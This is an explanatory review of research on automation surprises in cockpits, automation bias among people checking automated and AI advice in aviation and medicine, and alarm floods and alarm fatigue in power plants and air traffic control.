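In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) recreated the error with 12 airline pilots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The pilots believed they were testing a head-up display, a glass screen that overlays flight data on the view outside. On the fourth approach, an experimenter playing the co-pilot selected the vertical speed mode instead of the angle the pilot had asked for. One pilot noticed the wrong mode immediately. Another took over by hand after losing about 1,500 feet. Six took over only at about 500 feet above the ground, some nine seconds from impact at that rate of descent, and the other four flew into the ground.

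All 12 pilots were confused and worried by the steep descent. Some asked for speedbrakes or a shallower angle because they still thought the autopilot was following an angle. They had all noticed what the aircraft was doing, but 11 of the 12 had not worked out why. The set-up was harsh because none of them had flown an A320 or used a head-up display before, the head-up display did not show the mode, and the cover story drew their eyes away from the displays that did.

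### Indirect mode changes

In an early word processor, the mode stays the same until the user changes it. The user makes a mode error by giving a command that suits one mode while the machine is in another. Pilots can make the same error, but cockpit automation also changes mode by its own logic, which Woods and Sarter call an indirect mode change.

Some indirect changes are routine, such as the switch from climbing to levelling off as the aircraft nears its target altitude. Others protect the aircraft. For example, if a 737 pilot selects an excessive rate of climb in vertical speed mode, the automation switches to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. The most dangerous are side effects of a command the pilot gave for another reason.

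Sarter and Woods's main example is the 1990 crash of an Indian Airlines A320 at Bangalore. The aircraft had entered open descent, a mode in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot holds speed by lowering the nose. Pilots could select this mode deliberately by pulling the altitude knob. They could also enter it by pulling the speed knob in one particular mode, or by choosing a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Sarter and Woods believe the last of these happened at Bangalore, and they infer that the pilot, who died in the crash, did not know he was so close to the target. By their account, the crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

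Crews can miss a mode change even though the annunciator shows it as soon as the new mode engages. Pilots look at the annunciator when they expect a change, so they are least likely to look when the change is unexpected. They also have to interpret the mode label. A pilot who reads "V/S" still has to remember that vertical speed mode ignores the flight plan's altitude limits. Crews usually discover the problem when the aircraft flies through its assigned altitude, and by then they have lost some or all of the time they had to correct it.

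Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the pilot does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and what it will do next.

### Two state machines

The gap between pilot and automation can be described exactly by treating each as a state machine, which is a set of states together with a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. Inputs here include events, such as reaching an altitude, as well as the pilot's commands. Let δ be the autopilot's rule and δ′ the rule in the pilot's head. Let h(s) be the state in the pilot's model that corresponds to the autopilot's state s. The pilot predicts the autopilot correctly as long as

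h(δ(s, i)) = δ′(h(s), i)

for every state s and input i that comes up. If the two sides differ, the same input has taken the autopilot and the pilot's model to different states, and a surprise is on its way.

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, describe an aircraft climbing to an assigned altitude. The autopilot has just begun to capture that altitude, meaning that it has started to level the aircraft off. The controller then assigns a lower altitude that the aircraft has already climbed through. The pilot sets it, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off.

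Suppose the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet a minute towards 12,000 feet, and capture begins at 11,400 feet. In climb mode, this simplified autopilot flies to whatever altitude the pilot sets, whether above or below the aircraft. In capture mode, setting a new altitude cancels the old target, and the autopilot holds its current rate of climb until the pilot selects another mode.

| Event | State of the autopilot | State in the pilot's model |
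|---|---|---|
| Aircraft passes 11,000 feet | Climb, stop at 12,000 | Climb, stop at 12,000 |
| Aircraft passes 11,400 feet | Capture, stop at 12,000 | Climb, stop at 12,000 |
| Pilot sets 11,000 while passing 11,500 feet | Hold the rate of climb, with no altitude to stop at | Descend to 11,000 |
| Twenty seconds later | Climbing through 12,000 feet | Descending to 11,000, or already there |

The pilot's model has one state, "climb, stop at 12,000", but the autopilot has two. This mismatch is harmless as long as nobody touches the altitude knob, because the aircraft levels off at 12,000 either way. A pilot can safely ignore the difference between two modes if they respond alike to every input that might come up. Here they respond differently to the altitude knob, and the pilot has about 20 seconds to notice before the aircraft climbs into airspace that the controller may have given to another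 aircraft.

A pilot's mental model of the automation can be missing a state because the pilot forgot it, training didn't cover it, or the manuals left it out, as Boeing's did with an automatic trim function on the 737 MAX.

Mauro and colleagues gave this case to 89 airline pilots and asked for as many explanations as they could think of. About 49 per cent gave only acceptable explanations and 42 per cent gave none. Across five such cases, the share who gave only acceptable explanations ranged from 21 to 83 per cent. The easiest case was an aircraft that overshot a sharp turn on to the runway's beam, a mistake a pilot could also make flying by hand. The hardest was an automatic descent that missed an altitude restriction, where pilots cannot see the flight management system's calculations. Flying hours and experience with automation did not predict who did well. The percentages are only a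 rough guide to what pilots would understand in their own cockpits, because they answered a questionnaire without having to fly at the same time, and some of the cases may not have applied to the type they flew.

### How often crews are surprised

No one has a direct count of automation surprises, because most leave no trace outside the cockpit. Researchers have used incident reports, surveys and observers instead.

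Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, searched the 2012 reports in the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers voluntarily send accounts of incidents. A broad search for words related to automation found 558 reports from airline crews, of which 234 (42 per cent) described a surprise. This percentage cannot be used to estimate how many flights involve a surprise, because reporting is voluntary and the search selected reports that mentioned automation.

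In 149 of the 234 reports, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. The surprising event was itself an unexpected mode change in only ten. This fits Woods and Sarter's view that crews notice what the aircraft is doing before they notice the automation's mode. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change their instructions and pilots have to reprogram the automation quickly.

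Trippe and Mauro could identify what triggered the surprise in 213 cases, and in 140 of these it was the pilots' own actions. But 73 of those 140 crews were trying to follow an air traffic control instruction, and about 28 others were dealing with an equipment problem. Classifying all 140 cases simply as pilot error would leave out the situation most of the crews were responding to. Reports of faulty equipment are less reliable, because the pilots seldom followed up to say what the mechanics had found.

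Surveys come closer to measuring how often automation surprises happen. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used 200 questionnaires from pilots recruited mainly in the Netherlands, which suggested about three surprises per pilot per year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is very roughly one surprise in every 110 flights. Nine out of ten surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one of the 180 that pilots described led to damage. Each pilot could expect a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years. These rates depend on pilots' memories and on who chose to answer, and they exclude surprises that pilots did not notice.

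The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 incident reports and data from trained observers on 9,155 ordinary flights. Two FAA-sponsored committees had brought together the group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, including Sarter and Woods. Errors in selecting modes appeared in 27 per cent of the accidents, or about seven of the 26. The group had picked accidents that involved flight path management, so the figure doesn't apply to accidents in general.

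Observers had also written narratives of flights on which the crew used automation notably well or badly. How pilots used modes contributed to more than 40 per cent of the poor or marginal ratings in the busy phases at the start and end of a flight. Calling out and cross-checking the modes correctly did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided it had thought ahead about what each selection would do and briefed each other on it in more detail than the rules required.

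Pilots often recover from automation surprises in crude ways. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) put 12 Boeing 747-400 pilots through an hour of difficult events with a co-pilot who was working with the researchers. The pilots generally completed the flight successfully, but because of poor feedback they noticed disturbances late, after these had grown worse. They rarely diagnosed the cause, for lack of both knowledge and time. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) adds that many pilots used generic, inefficient recovery methods and relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences of an error.

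Skipping the diagnosis can be sensible. Most of Johnson and Pritchett's pilots who took over by hand meant to steady the aircraft first and look for the cause afterwards. But a pilot who never learns the cause may be surprised the same way again. Recovery does not always require flying by hand. In 110 of the 200 reports where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after, the crew recovered with some automation still on.

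### Complacency or ordinary sense-making

Researchers disagree about what kind of failure an automation surprise is. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 model starts with the individual. When automation works well for a long time, pilots trust it too much, so they check it less and lose awareness of the situation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field's 2016 model starts with the way people normally make sense of things. Pilots interpret each new signal based on what they already believe is happening, and they revise that belief only when the mismatch becomes too large to ignore. Even an attentive pilot can therefore be surprised if the signals are weak or the pilot's knowledge of the machine is incomplete.

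If complacency causes automation surprises, airlines should try to prevent them by improving how pilots monitor the automation. Better monitoring will help less if the cause is poor feedback and an overcomplicated machine, and the manufacturer will then have to do more of the work.

De Boer and Dekker used their survey to compare the two models and concluded that the sense-making model fits better. They reasoned that complacent pilots should lose a good deal of trust after a surprise, but 59 per cent reported no change. Complacent pilots should also need an alarm or a colleague to alert them, but 89 per cent said they had noticed the surprise themselves. Finally, complacent pilots should blame too much trust, whereas the sense-making model predicts that pilots will blame a lack of knowledge.

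The evidence on what is to blame for these surprises is much weaker than it looks. De Boer and Dekker report that 19 per cent of pilots cited a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems and only 12 per cent cited too much trust, but these percentages have different bases. Pilots could tick several causes, and they ticked 315 for 180 surprises. The 19 per cent is a share of the surprises, while the 12 per cent is a share of the ticks. Thirty-eight pilots cited too much trust, which is 21 per cent of the surprises and slightly more than the share citing a lack of knowledge.

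The most common answer by far was "system malfunction", at 63 per cent. De Boer and Dekker interpret this as misunderstanding, because certified aircraft systems seldom fail. They may well be right about most cases, but the survey included no check of any of them, and their conclusion about causes depends heavily on this interpretation. Answers to a separate question about surprises in general slightly support it. On a six-point scale of how often each factor is involved, lack of knowledge averaged 3.1 and too much trust 2.9.

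The answers about who noticed the surprise may also be biased, because pilots may prefer to remember that they caught the problem themselves. None of the Dutch survey's respondents said that air traffic control had discovered the surprise, while in the incident reports Trippe and Mauro studied, controllers noticed first or at the same time in 20 per cent of cases. Incident reports probably overstate how often controllers notice, since a pilot has more reason to file one after a controller has seen the deviation.

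The survey can show that most pilots do not come away from a surprise thinking they had trusted the automation too much, but it cannot show where they were looking beforehand or what they understood. Finding that out would require eye-tracking combined with knowledge tests, or experiments on automation bias in which the researcher controls how reliable the automation is. Both models may also be right about different parts of the same event. Too much trust could explain why a pilot didn't look, and a wrong belief could explain why the pilot misread what they saw when they did look.

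### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed what happened next in its 2012 final report. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 2:10:05 UTC, after ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the autothrust soon followed. The flight controls changed from normal law to alternate law, which no longer keeps the aircraft from stalling. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

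The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, and at 2:10:51 it began again and continued for 54 seconds. It stopped at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling. The system treated readings of the wing's angle to the air as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and without those readings the warning could not sound. Pulling the nose up, which was the wrong response to the stall, could therefore silence the warning. When the pilot later made the correct response and lowered the nose for a moment, the speed readings became valid and the warning returned.

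The recordings end at 2:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Everyone aboard died. The speed readings had been wrong for less than a minute, and the BEA concluded that the crew never understood they were in a stall.

The two-state-machine comparison explains part of this. A pull on the stick that is harmless in normal law can stall the wing in alternate law. One of the co-pilots read out the change of law, but the pilot flying kept pulling. The flight director's steering cues also disappeared and came back several times, and the BEA thought the pilot might have followed them when they indicated nose-up.

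Misleading feedback and lack of practice explain what the crew did after the disconnection better than complacency does. The autopilot had plainly disconnected, so the crew could no longer be trusting it too much, and neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The case is weak evidence about more ordinary surprises, in which the automation stays connected and the crew do not realise that anything has changed.

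### Remedies and the evidence for them

Engineers and airlines can narrow the gap between how the machine behaves and how pilots expect it to behave. They can make the machine's state easier to see, remove states and exceptions from its logic, or teach pilots a better mental model of the machine and a better response when that model fails.

Airbus has already modified the A320 panel so that vertical speed appears as four digits and no longer resembles an angle. Some newer aircraft show the selected targets and modes only on the main display, so pilots have to look where the active modes are shown. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group judged that such changes, together with more training and callouts, had been only partially successful, because mode errors remained common in its data. Trippe and Mauro propose also showing pilots the path that the automation is going to fly. This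 addresses the right problem, because a pilot could see in advance that the aircraft was not going to level off. But they based the proposal on incident reports and did not test such a display.

Simpler mode logic would prevent some surprises. In the example of the climbing aircraft, a designer could make capture mode respond to a new altitude exactly as climb mode does, and the pilot's simpler model would then be correct. The working group recommends fewer and simpler modes in the longer term. Mauro and colleagues doubt how far modes can be simplified, because the automation has to handle a complicated airspace with little help from the pilot. Their results suggest that complexity matters, since understanding fell as the automation grew more complex, but they studied only five cases, which also differed in other ways. Airlines also keep aircraft for decades, so even a good redesign would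 reach most cockpits slowly.

Training is the quickest remedy to introduce. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches that target or fails to. The working group cites a 2011 Boeing survey in which only 25 per cent of pilots said their training had prepared them adequately to use the flight management system on a new aircraft type. Sixty-two per cent needed three to twelve months of airline flying to feel comfortable with it.

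No course can cover every combination of modes, so trainers also teach crews how to handle surprise when it happens. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) developed one such technique for EASA in *Startle Effect Management*, and found that a classroom session followed by simulator coaching worked better than the classroom session alone. The pilots rated the course highly and felt confident they could use what they had learned. Their confidence is weaker evidence than their performance would be, especially since the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had also felt they understood their automation.

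## Why people miss errors in automation that is usually right

An automation surprise gives the crew something strange to notice. In the opposite failure, the machine makes a mistake, nothing looks odd, and the overseer lets it pass. Surveys are little help in studying these failures, because people cannot report errors they never noticed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them participants catch.

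### Three mechanisms and two kinds of error

Bainbridge pointed out that vigilance falls when a person watches for a long time and little happens. The person becomes less likely to notice a change, even while looking at the right display.

Experimenters use "complacency" to mean moving attention to other tasks because the machine seems to be handling this one. It need not involve laziness. A pilot with a radio call to answer will naturally check the altitude less often if the autopilot has held it for three hours.

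Automation bias affects the decision itself, because the person treats the machine's advice as the answer instead of as one piece of evidence. They may never look for other evidence, or may see it and explain it away. Sometimes they look straight at it without taking it in.

Shorter watches help people stay vigilant, and fewer competing tasks help reduce complacency. Neither does much for a rested loan officer who reads the automated decision before the rest of the file, or for a recruiter who sees an AI ranking before any CV.

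Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes by what the machine did. In an error of omission, the machine fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too, as when fraud software passes a forged payslip and the reviewer accepts it. In an error of commission, the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it, either without checking other information or despite contrary information. For example, a reviewer might decline a loan because the software labels a genuine payslip as forged.

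### The founding experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those in the alternating group.

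When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. This suggests that complacency is a better explanation for missed failures than falling vigilance, because people who had grown tired of watching should have missed failures in that condition too.

In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each faced 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, over eight simulated flights while tracking a moving target with a joystick. Half had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map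 were always correct.

The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41 per cent), and the unaided students missed 0.18 (about 3 per cent). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. It gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid would have done more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the 88.

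A person who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88. The students' oversight therefore added less than one correct response in a hundred to what the aid could have achieved alone. On average, they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors.

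In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights with similar traps. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Pilots also tended to falsely remember cues they had expected to see, which is another reason to distrust accounts given afterwards.

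### Experience, instructions and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They also concluded that practice does not cure complacency, that instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that teams are susceptible too.

Skitka's next experiment tested several of these remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error, but the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result may not apply to a partner whose only job is to check. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions,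 compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

Experience partly protects people from missing errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

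Firm procedures may get people to check automation more reliably than general instructions to be careful. In a survey of 273 pilots at one US airline, published in AeroSafety World (2010), 89 per cent said they almost always checked the programmed route against the flight plan or clearance, which the airline's manual explicitly required. Only 20 per cent said they almost always checked the automation's mode after an interruption, for which the manual gave little guidance. However, the pilots reported their own behaviour, and people are bound to forget more after an interruption whatever the manual contains.

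Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it encourages organisations to respond with training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes. Skitka's results support that objection, at least for omissions.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when those targets are rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found this in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes the effect as hard to reduce. Real targets make up well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial breast screening misses 20 to 40 per cent of cancers, and rarity is one of the causes.

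The errors of an accurate system are also rare targets for the people checking it. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes experiments in which people checked a mock model that drew boxes around targets in images. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall but accepted more of its misplaced boxes.

Some loss of detection is what a sensible decision-maker would show. Suppose each of the machine's answers gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it looks. For correct answers the impressions vary around 0, and for wrong answers around d, both following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong, an overseer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should object when the impression exceeds

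d/2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d

With d = 3, this overseer catches 70 per cent of the errors when the machine is wrong in 1 case in 20, but only 28 per cent when it is wrong in 1 in 500. The overseer is equally able to tell good answers from bad in both cases, but when errors are rarer, a slightly suspicious answer is much more likely to be correct.

The following illustration uses similar invented numbers for 10,000 cases.

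| | Machine wrong in 1 case in 20 | Machine wrong in 1 case in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the machine makes | 500 | 20 |
| Share the overseer catches | 70 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Errors caught | 350 | 6 |
| Errors that get through | 150 | 14 |
| Cases reviewed for each error caught | About 29 | About 1,667 |

More than 90 per cent fewer errors get through, so the better machine is clearly preferable even with weaker oversight. But the overseer now catches six errors instead of 350. Most of that drop comes from having fewer errors to catch rather than from reduced attention, since an overseer who caught 70 per cent of the 20 errors would still catch only 14.

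An overseer who catches six of the 20 errors can easily cancel out that benefit. If they wrongly overturn just one correct decision in a thousand, they add about ten errors, and the organisation ends up with about 24 instead of the 20 it would have had without an overseer.

Keeping supervisors vigilant requires higher pay as the AI becomes more accurate, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026).

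A visible failure can make people check more carefully, though perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested whether people noticed hidden defects in the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the older finding that people watch a machine more closely when its reliability keeps changing.

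### Professionals with current AI advice

Much of the recent experimental work on professionals comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent and the others 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The score covers all six cases, so the loss on the three with errors may have been about twice as large.

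A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three other language models produced the ratings, so the gain may come as much from extra machine checking as from better human judgement.

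Neither trial had a group working without AI, so neither can show how many of the errors the doctors would have made anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, made that comparison with 13 family doctors in Spain and 260 simulated consultations. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8 per cent of cases if they could see its suggestions and 38.8 per cent if they could not. Seeing the advice therefore accounts for at most about 17 of the 56 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI helped the doctors, whose top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without. One author works for the company that makes the system.

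Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after two weeks, with AI. Again the AI improved performance overall, but about 7 per cent of the time it led an expert to replace a correct assessment with a wrong one. Researchers often measure such influence by the weight of advice:

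weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first estimates 30 per cent, sees the AI suggest 50 and settles on 40 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own estimate. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the errors it caused larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so ordinary inconsistency between sessions may explain some of the changes in the experts' answers.

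Automation bias may be weaker in real work than in many laboratory studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it when experts performed tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with stronger effects used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and so have a reason to avoid extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

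### When relying on the machine is sensible

A person who follows an automated aid that is usually right may be acting as they should, even if it occasionally misleads them. To call that person complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how much they should have checked. *Models of Automation Surprise* points out that Parasuraman and Manzey's model assumes such a standard by treating one way of allocating attention as optimal.

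A simple version of that standard is that a check is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the machine is wrong, q is the probability that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss it would prevent and c is the cost of checking. If a check costs £2, checking the weaker machine in the table pays off when an error costs more than about £57. For the better machine, the figure is about £3,333. The harm from wrongly overturned decisions raises both.

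This defence of reliance has limits. The machine's average error rate is the right value of p only if nothing about the case gives a reason for doubt. L must also include harm to people other than the overseer and the employer, such as a borrower or a patient. In the threshold model above, if missing an error does 26 times as much harm as a needless objection, the overseer of the better machine should still catch about 70 per cent of its errors.

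By this standard, some of the students' behaviour in Skitka's experiment was reasonable. They had to track a target, and looking at the gauges less often freed attention for it. Obeying an instruction that an always-accurate gauge contradicted is harder to defend, since one glance at the gauge would have shown that the instruction was wrong. The radiologists had a better excuse because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. The trials in which half the advice was wrong show what happens when trust is badly misplaced, but they cannot show how often that happens in a clinic.

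Encouraging people to distrust automation in general could make their decisions worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task in which they answered first and then saw advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

A high rate of agreement with the machine therefore does not show whether an overseer is relying on it sensibly. An organisation has to measure the performance of the machine alone, the overseers alone and the two together on the same cases, and report results separately for cases the machine gets wrong. It also needs to know what evidence overseers look at before they agree, what resources checks take and what harm errors cause. If overseers catch errors when working alone but miss them when using the machine, as Skitka's students did, the machine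 is displacing their attention or judgement. If they would make the same mistakes without it, as the Spanish doctors often did, they need better information or more expertise, and telling them to pay more attention will not help much.

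## Alarm floods and alarm fatigue

Because people are poor at watching displays that rarely change, designers add alarms to alert them when something needs attention. But in an alarm flood, usually after one large disturbance, alarms arrive faster than the operator can read and act on them. Alarm fatigue builds up over months, as people who have heard many alarms that needed no action respond to new ones more slowly or not at all.

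Alarm fatigue can occur without an alarm flood. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts, which warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close, in upper airspace over West Africa. The alerts came over 11 months, an average of fewer than one a day, and 313 were false. The controllers could easily read every alert, but they had little reason to react to warnings that were so rarely correct.

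### Why one fault can set off hundreds of alarms

Most alarms in a power plant are setpoint alarms, which sound when a reading, such as the water level in a tank, crosses a fixed limit. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003) explains that designers typically chose these limits for a reactor running steadily at full power, when no alarms should be lit. Even when a reactor shuts down exactly as intended, dozens of readings are therefore outside their limits at once.

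EPRI analysed the alarm records of three trips at a site with pressurised water reactors, where each control room has 445 alarms on its panels. Two trips from full power set off 124 and 127 different alarms within about 10 to 12 minutes, and a trip from 27 per cent power set off 69. Many alarms came on, cleared and came on again, so the full-power trips produced 316 and 334 separate signals. At another plant, a trip combined with the loss of outside power produced 1,364 signals.

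The records show how alarms accumulate after a reactor trip. Within about three seconds of each trip, an alarm reported that control rods were at the bottom of the core, where they should be after a trip. Low-pressure and low-water alarms followed within seconds. About half a minute later, three alarms, one for each cooling loop, reported the same temperature change. One flow alarm came on 27 times in a single trip, which tends to happen when a reading hovers around its limit. Other readings cross two limits in turn, setting off a "low" alarm and then a "low-low" alarm.

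Operators mostly ignore the alarms in the first minutes and follow their emergency procedures, as they are trained to do. The flood still distracts them, and it can hide an alarm from a second, unrelated fault. At Three Mile Island, where more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes, the crew had trouble telling the important ones from the rest.

### The predictive value of an alarm

Alarm fatigue can develop even when the alarm is technically very good, because real faults are rare. Let p be the probability that something is wrong at a given check, h the probability that the alarm sounds if something is wrong, and f the probability that it sounds if nothing is. A true alarm then has probability ph and a false one (1 − p)f. The predictive value of the alarm, meaning the probability that something is wrong given that it has sounded, is the true alarms' share of the total:

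predictive value = ph ÷ (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, and that an alarm sounds for 99 per cent of faults and for 1 per cent of checks without a fault. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 999 of the 99,900 checks without a fault. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are true, although the alarm is correct in 99 per cent of checks. The same arithmetic applies to a fraud flag in a lender's review queue.

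An engineer can raise the predictive value by making the threshold stricter, but the alarm will then miss more faults. Signal detection theory, the source of the earlier model of an overseer judging suspicious answers, can be used to calculate this tradeoff. Suppose that readings vary in the same way as the impressions in that model, around 0 in a healthy plant and around 4.65 during a fault. A threshold of 2.33 gives the alarm just described, and thresholds of 3.09 and 3.72 give the next two rows of the table.

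| Threshold | Real faults announced, out of 100 | Real faults missed | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 99 | 1 | 999 | About 1 in 11 |
| 3.09 | 94 | 6 | 100 | Just under 1 in 2 |
| 3.72 | 82 | 18 | 10 | About 9 in 10 |

Moving from the first threshold to the second avoids about 900 false alarms but misses five more faults. Assuming operators respond to every alarm, the change seems worthwhile only if a missed fault does less than about 180 times the harm of a false alarm, and in a reactor it may do far more. But if false alarms led operators to ignore one alarm in ten at the first threshold, they would act on about 89 of the 100 faults, compared with up to 94 at the second.

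The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) treats the alarm and the operator as two detectors in series, each with its own threshold. The threshold that works best for the alarm alone may work badly for the alarm and operator together.

A stricter threshold also delays the alarm when a fault develops gradually. In the earlier example of boron dilution, lowering the alarm threshold from 1,900 to 1,850 parts per million would cut the time available from 21.6 minutes to about 11, less than the estimated 12 that operators need.

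### Ignoring alarms and distrusting silence

False alarms can teach people not to act when an alarm sounds. When an alarm misses faults, people stop assuming that all is well when it is silent, so they keep checking the instruments themselves and have less attention for other work.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* suggests that the two kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. Student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. When the alert gave more false alarms, the students complied with it less but tracked better. A more sensitive alert misses fewer conflicts, so the students may have felt safer not checking the traffic display while the alert was silent. They may also have spent less time answering alerts.

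Field data from air traffic control make the "cry wolf" account of false alarms less certain. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, found that controllers at US facilities did not respond to most alerts. Fatigue could explain this, but many alerts were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), the same researchers estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings at centres handling cruising aircraft were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers had responded, so the figures cannot be used to determine whether controllers were ignoring alerts that mattered.

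Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested the cry-wolf account more directly in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks from five facilities to work out whether each of 497 conflict alerts was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how quickly. They found that 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Contrary to the prediction that false alerts breed neglect, controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Aircraft at those facilities did not come too close to each other more often either.

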